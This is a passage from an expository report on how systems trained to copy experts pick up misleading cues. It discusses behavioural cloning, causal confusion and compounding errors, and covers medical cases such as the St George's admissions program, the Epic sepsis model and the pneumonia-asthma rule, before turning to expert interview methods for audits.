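where π_E is the expert's policy, sₜ is the recorded situation, uₜ is what only the expert knew, and eₜ is the disturbance from costs. Behavioural cloning learns to predict aₜ, disturbance included. Suppose fuel stays expensive for a month. High costs push up the price in the first week and ticket sales fall, and in the second week costs are still high, so the price stays up. The record then shows high prices following weak sales, and a system may learn to charge more when few people are buying, which no expert intended.

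Their remedy uses older history. If a disturbance dies out after k steps, the situation k steps ago is unrelated to today's disturbance but still helps to predict today's situation. They therefore predict today's situation from the older one and fit the policy to that prediction, which leaves the disturbance out. Economists call the older situation an instrumental variable. The method requires knowing roughly how long disturbances last, and it assumes that they simply add to the expert's action. It also gets weaker as k grows, because older sales figures predict this week's less well.

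Information that only the expert had is harder to recover. The system can at best infer some of it from the history and act on the average of what the expert would have done. An airline has a long series of past prices to infer from, but a newly arrived patient may have no history in the record.

### Coincidences of site, equipment and season

If the nurse spent the winter at a clinic for the elderly and the summer at a sports ground, the month will predict her decisions. This correlation comes from how the record was assembled, not from any influence of the month on her judgement of a patient. The next section describes real hospital systems that picked up cues like this.

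Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, show the same thing in large robot models. They tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings pooled from many datasets. In a simulated scene, they told each model to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The recordings of the two tasks came from different datasets in the collection, so the models were apparently selecting the task by how the scene looked and ignoring the instruction. The paper does not establish which feature of the scene they used.

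A smaller experiment with a real robot arm isolates the effect of camera position. The researchers took π0, a large model already trained on a wide range of robot data, and trained it further on two tasks. They filmed all demonstrations of one task from position A and all demonstrations of the other from position B, then swapped the positions for testing. The robot succeeded in only 20% of these tests, and often carried out the task it had been shown from that camera position instead.

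The paper also gives a formula for how strongly the two go together. For two datasets that share no tasks and no camera positions, it measures the link between task and position, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

link = 4 / (D + 4),

where D adds up the variety of tasks and of positions within each dataset, measured in bits. If each dataset has a single task and a single position, D is 0 and the link is 1, so the position gives away the task completely. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common positions, each kind of variety contributes 2 bits, D is 8 and the link falls to a third. It never reaches zero, because the position still reveals which dataset a recording came from.

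Overlap between the datasets breaks the link between camera position and task. When Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, success in the swapped tests rose to 75% and the robot stopped doing the wrong task, even though they had added nothing new about the original two objects. Generating artificial images of each original task from the other position helped less, raising success to 55%. But when they raised the number of camera positions from two to ten in a simulation with a different model, and gave every task its own position, success on unfamiliar combinations fell to zero because the position again identified the task.

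Records from eight more clinics may therefore help the hospital little if each clinic sees a different kind of patient. Having the nurse work at the elderly clinic for a few weeks in summer might help more.

### When the expert uses a bad cue

Sometimes the system has copied the expert correctly and the expert is at fault. For example, a clerk may hold invoices from suppliers with foreign-sounding names, or a loan officer may mark down applicants from one part of town. The name and the address are bad reasons for a decision, but they are not spurious cues in the sense used here, because the expert did base the decision partly on them.

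Better recording and more varied cases will not remove wrong cues that come from the expert's own habits. The expert may be unaware of a habit or unwilling to admit to it, so the system's behaviour could be the first sign of it. If a system relies on a cue that the expert denies using, an auditor therefore cannot assume that the expert does not use it.

### Predicting an action and intervening on a cue

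The best-known account of these failures is *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). The paper gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One system learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, and another learns from the same images with the dashboard blacked out. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well. On the road, the system that can see the dashboard brakes only when the light is already on, so it fails to brake for a pedestrian, while the other system drives well. This is an illustration, not an experiment, but it shows that a system performing worse when given more information is the sign to look for.

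Their analysis relies on a distinction from the theory of causation. P(A | X) is the probability of an action A among cases where a cue has the value X. P(A | do(X)) is the probability of A when someone sets the cue to X. In the nurse's record, P(urgent | tick) is 190 out of 200, or 95%. If a researcher instead tossed a coin to decide whether to tick the blood culture field before the nurse saw each patient, and she ignored the field, she would mark about 20% of patients urgent either way, so P(urgent | do(tick)) is 20%. Behavioural cloning learns the first kind of probability, but a system needs the second kind to behave like the expert when circumstances change. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a system that gets all the probabilities of the second kind right must be using the same causes as the expert.

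The coin toss also distinguishes a misled system from a bad expert. Changing the tick, the wheelchair or the month wouldn't change the nurse's decision, so a system that relies on any of them has been misled. Changing the supplier's name would change the clerk's decision, so a system that relies on the name has learned the clerk's own bad judgement.

The experiments used two simulated control tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and making a one-legged robot hop, and three Atari video games, Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs that had learned the tasks by trial and error. One group of systems learned from the ordinary record of the expert's demonstrations. A second group was also given the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both groups predicted held-out actions almost perfectly. When performing the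 tasks themselves, the systems given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the first group or failed completely. In Pong, they played worse than the first group even though they predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

Another result is a reason not to sort the cues by statistics alone. For the hill-climbing car, the researchers measured how much information each cue carried about the expert's action. The two cues the expert used scored 0.38 and 0.71 bits. The previous action, which the expert did not use, scored 0.65, well above one of the true causes. When the researchers controlled for the preceding situation and action, as standard methods for finding causes in recorded data do, all three scores fell below 0.03, as if none of the cues mattered. The car's position and speed follow exactly from its situation a moment earlier and what the driver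 did, so they add no information to a record that already contains both. To find the true causes, the researchers had to let the system act or question the expert.

The researchers planted the misleading cue in all these tests, so the tests show what can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. The paper also reproduces a table from a more natural setting, a driving study by Dequan Wang and colleagues that used the realistic streets of the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two otherwise identical systems learned to drive, one with information about the car's recent path and one without.

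| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

A developer who looked only at the first row would choose the system with history, even though it drove little more than half as far and had about twice as many collisions. The spreads on the last two rows are wide, so the exact ratios mean little. The table also doesn't show why adding history made the driving worse. Copying the previous action is a plausible explanation, but a system with more inputs may also just have more ways to go wrong.

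### Why more of the same data may not help

A larger record drawn in the same way contains the same correlations. If the hospital records 10,000 patients instead of 1,000, it can expect about 1,900 ticks among 2,000 urgent patients and 100 among the rest, and the rule that uses only the tick will still be right 98% of the time.

The useful records are those in which the tick doesn't match the nurse's decision. There are 20 of these among the first 1,000 patients, and there would be about 200 among 10,000. The extra ones can help if the records contain all the signs the nurse used, because a flexible system could then learn that those signs predict her decision better than the tick does. But if she relied partly on skin colour and nobody recorded it, the tick carries extra information about her decision, and a system with unlimited data would still use it. Neural networks also tend to learn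 simple patterns first, and a single tick is much simpler than a combination of pulse, temperature and breathing rate.

Codevilla and colleagues found that more training data could make a driving system worse. They trained systems on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the 10-hour version did best in most conditions, especially in dense traffic and unfamiliar surroundings. As the amount of training data increased, a larger share of trips failed because the car stayed still. They argue that most driving is uneventful, so extra hours add many more examples of ordinary behaviour and very few of the rare events that the system would learn from.

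That may be only part of the explanation. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) built a simulator in which a programmed expert performs robot tasks with some of the quirks of human movement, including occasional mistakes and recoveries. They compared training on 10,000 and 50,000 recordings for one task, and on 10,000 and 30,000 for another. Robots trained on the larger set performed slightly worse, even though both sets came from the same source, so the result cannot be due to a difference in the kind of data. Networks four times as large showed the same pattern. Park and Levine suggest that a system that closely follows a smaller set of recordings may enter unfamiliar situations less often, but they do not settle the question.

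A second experiment in the paper is more troubling for anyone who relies on held-out accuracy. The simulator can generate new demonstrations as fast as the system can learn from them, so the data never run out. The researchers gave four systems the same information and changed only the scale of the numbers, such as multiplying the position coordinates by ten. The four had almost identical prediction errors on the expert's recordings but quite different success rates at the task. They had learned to act like the expert in situations the expert had encountered, but they did different things elsewhere. Comparing their actions with the expert's in situations the robots themselves got into better predicted which would succeed.

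### How small errors compound

Triage decisions are largely independent of one another, but in many tasks each action changes what the system sees next. A small error rate on the recorded demonstrations can then become a large one in use.

Suppose a task has T = 50 steps and the system disagrees with the expert on a share ε = 0.001 of recorded steps. If each mistake stayed isolated, the system would make T × ε = 0.05 mistakes per task, or one mistake in every twenty tasks.

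In the worst case, the first mistake puts the system in a situation the expert never encountered, where it has learned nothing useful, and it gets every later step wrong too. If a first mistake is equally likely at each of 50 steps, with a probability of 0.001, the expected number of wrong steps is 0.001 × (50 + 49 + … + 1), or about 1.3 per task. The expected number is highest when all the first mistakes happen on the first step. The system then gets all 50 steps wrong in 5% of tasks, for an average of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 wrong steps per task. This matches the general upper limit from a 2011 paper by Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell, T² × ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the average error rate per step. It is fifty times the 0.05 wrong steps expected when mistakes are isolated. In all three cases, about 95% of tasks have no mistakes, and the difference is in how many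 steps go wrong in the other 5%.

This limit describes the worst case. Real tasks often involve fewer wrong steps, because many mistakes are easy to recover from. Spencer and colleagues give a tighter limit for some of these tasks. If the system never gets into any situation more than C times as often as the expert did, the expected number of wrong steps is at most T × C × ε. With C = 4, that is 0.2 per task instead of 2.5. A developer can lower C by also recording experts as they get out of trouble. If the system reaches a situation that the experts never got into, there is no finite C and only the T² limit applies.

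Compounding errors do not explain every failure in a long task. In Park and Levine's simulator, robots that chose a new action fifty times a second almost always failed at two simple tasks, while robots that committed to half a second of movement at a time did much better. Fewer choices mean fewer chances to go wrong, but on one of the tasks, a robot that chose just as often as the failing robot also did well when it acted on a slightly out-of-date view, up to nine steps old.

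### Confusion about causes, or feedback?

Spencer and colleagues object that much of what people call causal confusion has little to do with causes. They describe a car learning to stop at a yellow light. In the recorded demonstrations, the driver's previous action nearly always predicts the next one, so the system learns to rely on it. On the road, the previous action it takes as input is its own, so after braking once by mistake, it goes on braking. On this account, the failure is a distribution shift that the system brings about by acting, and the compounding-error argument already covers it.

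In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the record contained everything that influenced the expert's action, so there was no hidden confounder. Among cases alike in every other recorded respect, observing a cue and setting it would therefore lead to the same prediction of the expert's action. Given unlimited data covering every possible situation, a flexible enough system would learn the expert's policy whether or not it could see the previous action. If real systems fail, they must have had too little data or too restricted a model.

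To support this, Spencer and colleagues ran ordinary behavioural cloning on seven standard control tasks, with and without the previous action as an input. It made no real difference on the hill-climbing car, which the earlier paper had used to show the problem. The average score was −105.4 with the previous action and −107.8 without it, where higher is better. Four other tasks also showed little change. On the remaining two, both simulated walking robots, including the previous action lowered average scores by about 13% and 17%, but scores varied so much between runs that the drops may be chance. Spencer and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to weaker training and unsuitable networks. They also point out that Wen and colleagues' network did well in many of their tests even without the part designed to remove the previous action.

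These results weaken the case that seeing the previous action is itself harmful. They do not show that it is safe in harder tasks, because the standard tests are, by the paper's own account, too easy to reveal compounding errors.

The claim about data is open to a direct test, and Park and Levine have since provided one. They gave a simulated robot about half a second of history on a basic task, with an endless supply of fresh demonstrations. The robot predicted the expert better than one without history and performed worse. A shortage of data cannot be the reason. This doesn't refute the objection, which also requires the data to cover every situation, and an endless supply of competent demonstrations still leaves out most of the situations that an incompetent robot gets into. The paper itself cannot say whether the robot was copying its previous action or was just more easily thrown by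 unfamiliar inputs. (Levine is also an author of the 2019 paper, so this is not a fully independent check, although the result favours neither side very clearly.)

Feedback is probably the better description of the inertia problem and of most failures that involve the previous action, but it does not fit the other routes. The front-desk rule fails on its first patient, before its output has affected anything. The robot arm did the wrong task because the researchers had changed the camera position. Spencer and colleagues agree that hidden confounders would cause poor performance even with unlimited data.

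The evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from studies of robots. A language model fine-tuned on office work also receives its own earlier actions as input, so it could fail in the same way, but these studies don't show how often it would.

The choice between the two accounts affects what a developer does next. If feedback is the problem, Spencer and colleagues propose running the system in a simulator to see which situations it gets into, then giving more weight in training to recorded cases that resemble them. This needs no further help from the expert, but it does require a good simulator, which is easier to build for a car than for a hospital, and a record with enough similar cases. At the front desk, every patient has a blank blood culture field. Reweighting the nurse's record to match would discard the 200 patients with a tick and leave 800, of whom she marked only ten urgent. Those ten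 are also a poor sample, because she probably marked most of them urgent for something other than an infection.

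## Cases from medicine and admissions

In the late 1970s a London medical school built a program to copy its admissions panel's decisions, and the program copied the panel's prejudices too. The other systems described here come from hospitals and mostly predict patient outcomes such as death or serious infection. They learned from records that clinicians create as they work, so clinicians' decisions can distort their predictions even though the systems were not built to copy those decisions.

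### St George's Hospital Medical School

Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff at St George's, wrote the program to reduce the work of choosing which applicants to interview. According to Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal, he based it on a careful analysis of how staff made their choices. He then adjusted it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection. (The AI Incident Database reprints the editorial but dates it 1998.)

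The program scored applicants on details from the national application form. The form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and people with non-European names were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. Of about 2,000 applicants a year, as many as 60 may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, found this out by chance. He recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) that in November 1986 he passed the open door of an office where William Evans, a junior administrator, was entering applications. Collier asked him to enter the applicant on the screen as a white man, and the program gave a score of 19. He then asked Evans to enter the same applicant as a non-white woman, and the score rose to 37. Higher scores were worse, and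 Evans explained that the white man would get an interview and the non-white woman would not.

Both entries changed at once, so the 18-point difference does not show how much each one counted, although Evans said race counted much more than sex. Franglen then walked in, and when Collier told him the program was illegal, he replied, "It used to be worse". Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of discrimination. In a written answer, UK Parliament's *St Georges Medical School*, a minister said that the Commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and that the school accepted the findings.

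The school had missed earlier chances to discover the problem. A senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised concerns in 1984, but his manager told him to keep them confidential. The Commission criticised both the staff who did not know what the program contained and those who knew but did not report it.

In the terms used here, sex and race were not spurious cues at St George's, because the panel had apparently used them too. Lowry and Macpherson state that the program reflected an existing bias and did not introduce a new one. Collier's test supports only the claim that the program used sex and race, since he changed the entries for the program and not for the panel. In principle, the panel might have been marking applicants down for weak English, with surname only a proxy for it. That is unlikely, because according to the editorial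 everyone who applied on this form would have had a good command of English.

The program's close match with the panel could not have exposed the bias, because the panel's gradings contained it. If Franglen had removed sex and race from the program, the correlation would probably have fallen, and a developer who cared only about the correlation would have put them back. The school had hoped the program would remove inconsistencies, but it also applied the bias consistently, like the formula fitted to the loan officer's ratings.

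About 12% of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, which suggests that other schools may have discriminated more. But St George's had written its policy into a program, so Collier could enter the same applicant twice and compare the scores, which is much harder to do with a committee that reads each form once.

### Blood tests at four in the morning

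A hospital record contains a patient's test results and also shows that somebody ordered the tests, which is evidence of what that person suspected. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how informative these orders are, using the records of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals over one year.

Their main example is the white blood cell count, which can be abnormally high in an infection and abnormally low after some cancer treatments. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive about three years later. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even when their count was abnormal. Of those with a low count, 93.0% were alive, as were 91.4% of those with a high count. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test at that hour is a bad sign whatever the result.

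The interval between tests was also associated with survival. Patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test had a survival rate of 78.9%. For patients who had gone at least a year without a test, the rate was over 95% even when the new result was abnormal.

Agniel and colleagues repeated the comparison for many other laboratory tests. For each one, they built a simple model that predicted survival from the patient's age, sex and race, then checked whether adding the test results or the timing improved it more. When they used two consecutive tests per patient, at least one of these additions improved the model for 174 kinds of test. Timing helped more than the results for 118 of them (68%).

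These models were deliberately crude, built to compare two sources of information and not for use on patients. A serious model would include diagnoses, medication and much else, and the timing of the test might then add less. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day. Part of the effect comes from the setting, because early-morning tests are much more common among patients staying in hospital than among people visiting a clinic. Accounting for this explained some, but not all, of the link between the hour of the test and survival.

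The study therefore shows that the record contains a misleading cue, but not that any working system relied on it. If a model did learn to treat a 4 am blood test as a bad sign, and a hospital then moved its routine tests from the afternoon to 4 am to suit the laboratory, the model would rate many ordinary patients as likely to die, although their health had not changed.

### Predicting from the bill

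If clinicians' actions are so informative, a model might do well without any measurements of the patient. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues tested this in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021), using billing data from 42.9 million hospital admissions in the United States. The bills listed the tests, drugs and procedures for each patient's first calendar day in hospital, but not test results, vital signs or doctors' notes. The models also received basic details such as age, type of insurance and how the patient came to be admitted.

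The researchers compared these models with published models that used full medical records from two hospitals. The usual measure of accuracy for such models is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1.

| Outcome | Billing data | Full records |
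|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The models built on bills performed nearly as well as the full-record models despite some handicaps. If a patient arrived at 11:30 p.m., for example, the billing model had half an hour of data, while the full-record model had 24 hours.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar accuracy may be inferring clinicians' suspicions from their orders. They describe a patient with chest pain whose doctor orders a troponin test, which detects damage to the heart. A model can learn that such an order makes a heart attack more likely and use it to predict death quite well, but the prediction gives the doctor no new information. It can also be misleading when the test result is normal, since the doctor may then rule out a heart attack while the model still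 rates the patient as high risk because the test was ordered.

This is a plausible account of what the full-record models do, but the comparison does not prove it. Two models can be about equally accurate while using different information, and these two used data on different patients from different hospitals. A bill also reflects the patient's condition to some extent, since sicker people need more treatment. To find out what the full-record models relied on, someone would have to remove the orders from their data and measure how much accuracy they lost. The billing models are more useful as a benchmark. A developer who claims that a system adds something to clinicians' judgement should at least show that it beats a model given only a record of what the clinicians did.

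### A sepsis alert that came after the suspicion

The strongest evidence about a system in use concerns the Epic sepsis model, made by the medical records company Epic and one of the most widely used tools of its kind in US hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment improves the odds of survival. Every 20 minutes, the model uses the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Its inputs include whether the patient has received antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect sepsis.

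*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the model's scores for 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. The researchers evaluated the model three times, changing only the time at which they stopped counting scores. The first evaluation covered the whole stay, and the second stopped when the patient met a formal definition of sepsis. The third stopped at the first sign that clinicians were acting on a suspicion of sepsis, which could be an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. The hospital sent an alert when the score reached 6, so the researchers also calculated how many septic patients would have triggered an alert and how many alerts would have been correct.

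| Scores counted | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, about 5% of the model's alerts were correct, roughly the same share the hospital would get by sending alerts for patients picked at random.

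The second row counts only predictions made before sepsis officially began, but this does not make the test fair, because clinicians often act before then too. In 85% of the septic stays, they had ordered one of the tests or treatments before the patient met the definition. In a separate survey, *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians responded to descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. A model can therefore predict sepsis before its official onset and still be hours behind the doctor.

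The researchers looked at each kind of order separately. The AUROC fell most, from 0.62 to 0.53, when they counted only the scores from before a blood culture was ordered. This closely resembles the invented hospital example in the previous section, where a rule matched the triage nurse by checking whether anyone had ordered a blood culture.

Some of the fall could simply reflect having less data earlier in a stay. Septic patients' records contained a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when the patients met the definition of sepsis. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09 is more than half of the Epic model's drop of 0.15, so having to predict earlier could explain more than half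 of the Epic model's fall.

The scoring method may also have contributed. The researchers represented each stay by its highest score up to the cut-off. Half of the septic patients met the definition within five hours of admission, while patients without sepsis typically stayed for more than three days and so had many more chances to reach a high score. This could help explain how a model ends up slightly below 0.5.

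Even allowing for both points, the model did not do what it was installed to do, which was to identify septic patients before their doctors began to act. Donna Tjandra, an author of the study, explains in Smith's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that data recorded after a doctor suspects sepsis can make a model's performance "appear strong" without helping doctors or patients. The study covers only one hospital, though, and orders are only a rough sign of when a doctor began to suspect sepsis.

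### Related findings from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have found the same leak in other kinds of model, sometimes with much smaller effects. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (2026) is the closest to learning from expert decisions, because its models recommend treatments for hospital patients who are getting worse. The researchers retested the models only on patients who had not received the treatment in question in the previous 48 hours. Accuracy fell for almost every algorithm and treatment, but the AUROC typically dropped by less than 0.05.

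The paper gives leakage as one likely reason, since some treatments leave clear markers in the record once they start, and a model can then recommend what the patient is already getting. It also suggests that the untreated patients were harder to judge, because clinicians had already treated the obvious cases. Both would cause the same fall in accuracy, so this test cannot distinguish between them. The models still kept most of their accuracy, unlike the sepsis model.

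*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (2025) is about the codes hospitals use to bill for diagnoses. Staff can revise these codes during a stay and finalise them only after the patient has left. In the paper's hypothetical example, a patient arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, develops septic shock and dies several days later after a cardiac arrest. On the first day, the only code available would be for abdominal pain. A researcher who downloads the finished record gets all the codes at once, and a model that "predicts" death from the cardiac arrest code will appear very accurate. This is the same leak as the "dispute opened" status on the clerk's invoices, and it has the same remedy.

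Clinicians' choices are harder to remove from data when gaps in the data reveal them. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that uses 39 kinds of laboratory measurement, although doctors rarely order all of them together. The researchers trained a second model to fill in the gaps, but acknowledge that the first could still partly detect which tests doctors had ordered. They therefore ran separate analyses to measure how much this contributed to the first model's predictions, a check that more developers could run.

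### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the best-known medical case, the misleading cue was a fact about the patient that everyone knew from the start, so saving an earlier copy of the record would not have helped. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the case. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

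The project also tested a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule was true of the patients in the record because doctors usually sent people with both conditions straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the intensive care that had lowered these patients' risk.

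The project's members assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered the risk. They could have corrected this, for instance by removing asthma from the data, but they worried that the networks might have learned other patterns of this kind that nobody could see. They therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients, although it was less accurate. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could change that weight by hand.

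Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and used a model that adds up separate contributions from each feature and from some pairs of features. Each contribution can be graphed and inspected. The model was the most accurate of those they compared, with an AUROC of 0.857 on held-out patients, and it had learned the asthma pattern too. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients likewise received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

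Their graphs also revealed quirks of record keeping. About 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Apparently staff had entered every normal rate as zero. If a hospital recorded a normal heart rate as 80, the model would receive a value that was absent from its training data.

The pneumonia models predicted patients' outcomes rather than copying doctors' decisions. A system trained to copy admission decisions would probably have handled asthma better, because the doctors sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. The psychology evidence discussed earlier suggested that learning from reliable outcomes can work better than copying judgements, but the asthma case is an important exception. When experts' actions change the outcomes, a model can rate patients as low risk because they were treated successfully.

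The asthma pattern was real, and more data would not have removed it. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unedited model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict how patients will fare under the care they normally get. The model needs repair before a hospital can use it to choose that care. Held-out accuracy does not show whether the model is suitable for the hospital's purpose, because the asthmatic patients in the test set had also received the usual intensive treatment. Correcting the fault might even have slightly lowered the model's test score, as with sex and race at St George's.

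The explanation about intensive care comes from knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma. We cannot use the model to confirm it, because the model's 46 features did not include the care each patient received. The project rejected the neural networks before anyone used them on patients, so nobody knows how much harm they would have done.

### Warning signs

Each of the faulty systems did well on the test its developers or users would normally have used. The admissions program closely matched the panel, the sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.87 over whole stays, and the pneumonia networks were the most accurate models in their project. Sound systems also score well, so a high score is not suspicious in itself. An auditor should be more concerned if a model does nearly as well when given only what clinicians ordered, or if it is more accurate than anyone could reasonably be with the information available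 at the time.

A sharp fall in accuracy when the time of prediction changes is a more specific sign, and the sepsis model is the clearest example. A fall in accuracy at a new hospital can be another sign, because hospitals differ in when they order tests and how they fill in records. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model built on such habits might work only in the two hospitals they studied. The evidence for this second sign is weaker, because none of these studies moved a model from one hospital to another and traced a sharp fall in accuracy to a particular cue. The robot arm that did the wrong task when researchers swapped the camera positions demonstrates the problem more clearly. A model that faithfully copies a bad cue from experts may show no fall at all. If another medical school had shared the St George's panel's prejudices, the program would have matched that school's decisions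 too.

The people who found the faults also knew the work. Collier had studied discrimination in medical admissions for years. The asthma rule looked wrong only to someone who knew how asthma affects a person with pneumonia, and the team that tested the sepsis model included doctors and knew that treatment often begins before the formal diagnosis. Knowledge was not always enough, since Evans understood the admissions program two years before Collier saw it but could not get anyone to act. An auditor would benefit from speaking to the people who enter the data, as well as to the experts whose decisions the system is supposed to match.

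These cases don't show how common such faults are. Researchers and journals have more reason to publish a striking failure than an audit that found nothing wrong, and some faults are much easier to find than others. Collier could find one by retyping two entries, and the pneumonia researchers could find one by reading a rule. A neural network with the same fault might run for years without anyone noticing. To estimate a rate, someone would have to choose systems without knowing whether they were faulty, apply the same checks to all of them and publish every result, including small effects like those in the study of ward treatments.

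## Interviewing experts to find out which cues should matter

An auditor needs to know which cues are right before testing whether a system relies on the wrong ones. If the auditor runs the tests first and then asks an expert about any odd results, the expert may find reasons to justify them. For example, if the triage nurse hears that the system rates patients as more urgent when they arrive by wheelchair, she may say this is reasonable because people who cannot walk tend to be sicker. The auditor might then accept a cue that the nurse has never used. This is less likely if the nurse lists her cues before seeing the system's results.

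A list also helps the auditor decide what to test, because a record with 30 fields contains 435 pairs, too many to examine one by one. And the list can reveal cues the system never received. The nurse looks at skin colour, which nobody records, so an auditor who only altered recorded fields would never learn that it mattered.

### Three interviews and a summary table

The knowledge-audit interview is the second of three interviews in Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA), which Gary Klein's firm Klein Associates developed for the US Navy. Militello, Hutton and colleagues describe the method and their tests of it in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (1997). The Navy wanted its course designers, who were not psychologists, to be able to find out what experienced sailors knew and put it into training. ACTA was not designed for auditing software, so an auditor has to adapt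 the results, but the interviews need little change.

The first interview produces a *task diagram*. The interviewer asks the expert to break the task into three to six steps and to say which need the most judgement. The limit keeps them from spending an hour on details. A triage nurse might list greeting the patient, asking about symptoms, measuring vital signs, assigning a priority and checking again later, and say that the second and fourth are the hardest. The remaining interviews concentrate on those steps.

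The knowledge-audit interview covers eight categories of expert skill. Each has a *probe*, a question that asks for an example from the expert's own experience. The table below paraphrases the everyday versions of these probes given in *Developing cognitive task analysis and the importance of socio-cognitive competence/insight* (Gore, Banks and McDowall, 2018).

| Probe | What the interviewer asks |
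|---|---|
| Past and future | Have you ever arrived partway through and known how things got there and where they were going? |
| Big picture | What are the main things you have to keep track of? |
| Noticing | When has something jumped out at you that other people missed? |
| Job smarts | What have you learned to do that gets more done with less effort? |
| Improvising | When have you departed from the usual procedure, or seen a chance to do better? |
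| Self-monitoring | When have you realised that you had to change how you were working? |
| Anomalies | When have you spotted something unusual, or sensed that something was wrong? |
| Equipment difficulties | When have your instruments pointed one way and your judgement another? |

After each example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the expert used, and then why a less experienced person would have found the situation hard. In an early version, these two questions came in the opposite order. Students who tried it had trouble switching from the expert's point of view to the novice's and back, so Militello and colleagues changed the order to require only one switch.

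The question about novices is especially useful for an audit because a system trained on recorded demonstrations can resemble a beginner who has learned a rule that usually works. The expert's answer often identifies the cue behind that rule.

### Searching a building after an explosion

In the ACTA report, a fire commander was asked about search and rescue. In response to the probe about past and future, he described an explosion in a row of offices. He would search the office areas first, rather than the place where the explosion happened.

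His cues included the building's material safety data sheets, which describe the dangerous chemicals on the premises. He learned from them that the explosion had happened where such chemicals were kept. He also considered where people were most likely to be, and the safety of his own crew. A novice might not think to consult the data sheets, and would probably start at the source of the explosion and work outwards, because firefighters learn to do this in most other kinds of incident.

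Suppose a fire service had trained a system on records of past searches. If most of the searches involved ordinary fires, the system could do very well by always recommending the source. The commander's answer gives an auditor a reason to check explosions separately. It also shows that the system needs the data sheets, or other information about the chemicals, to make the right recommendation.

Other probes brought out cues that an incident log probably wouldn't contain. When asked about noticing, the commander said that he and his partner stop, hold their breath and listen for victims breathing, crying or knocking things over. Novices sometimes mistake their own breathing for a victim's. When asked about the big picture, he listed the source of the hazard, the likely location of victims, the ways in and out, and other hazards. Novices tend to concentrate on just one of these, such as the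 victims.

### A case in front of the expert

In the third interview, the *simulation interview*, the interviewer gives every expert the same difficult case. The case can be a video or a full simulator, but a page of text is enough, because Militello and colleagues found that realism mattered less than whether the case was challenging. The expert studies the case and lists its main decisions. For each one, the interviewer asks what the expert would do, what the expert thinks is happening, which cues led to that view and what mistakes an inexperienced person might make.

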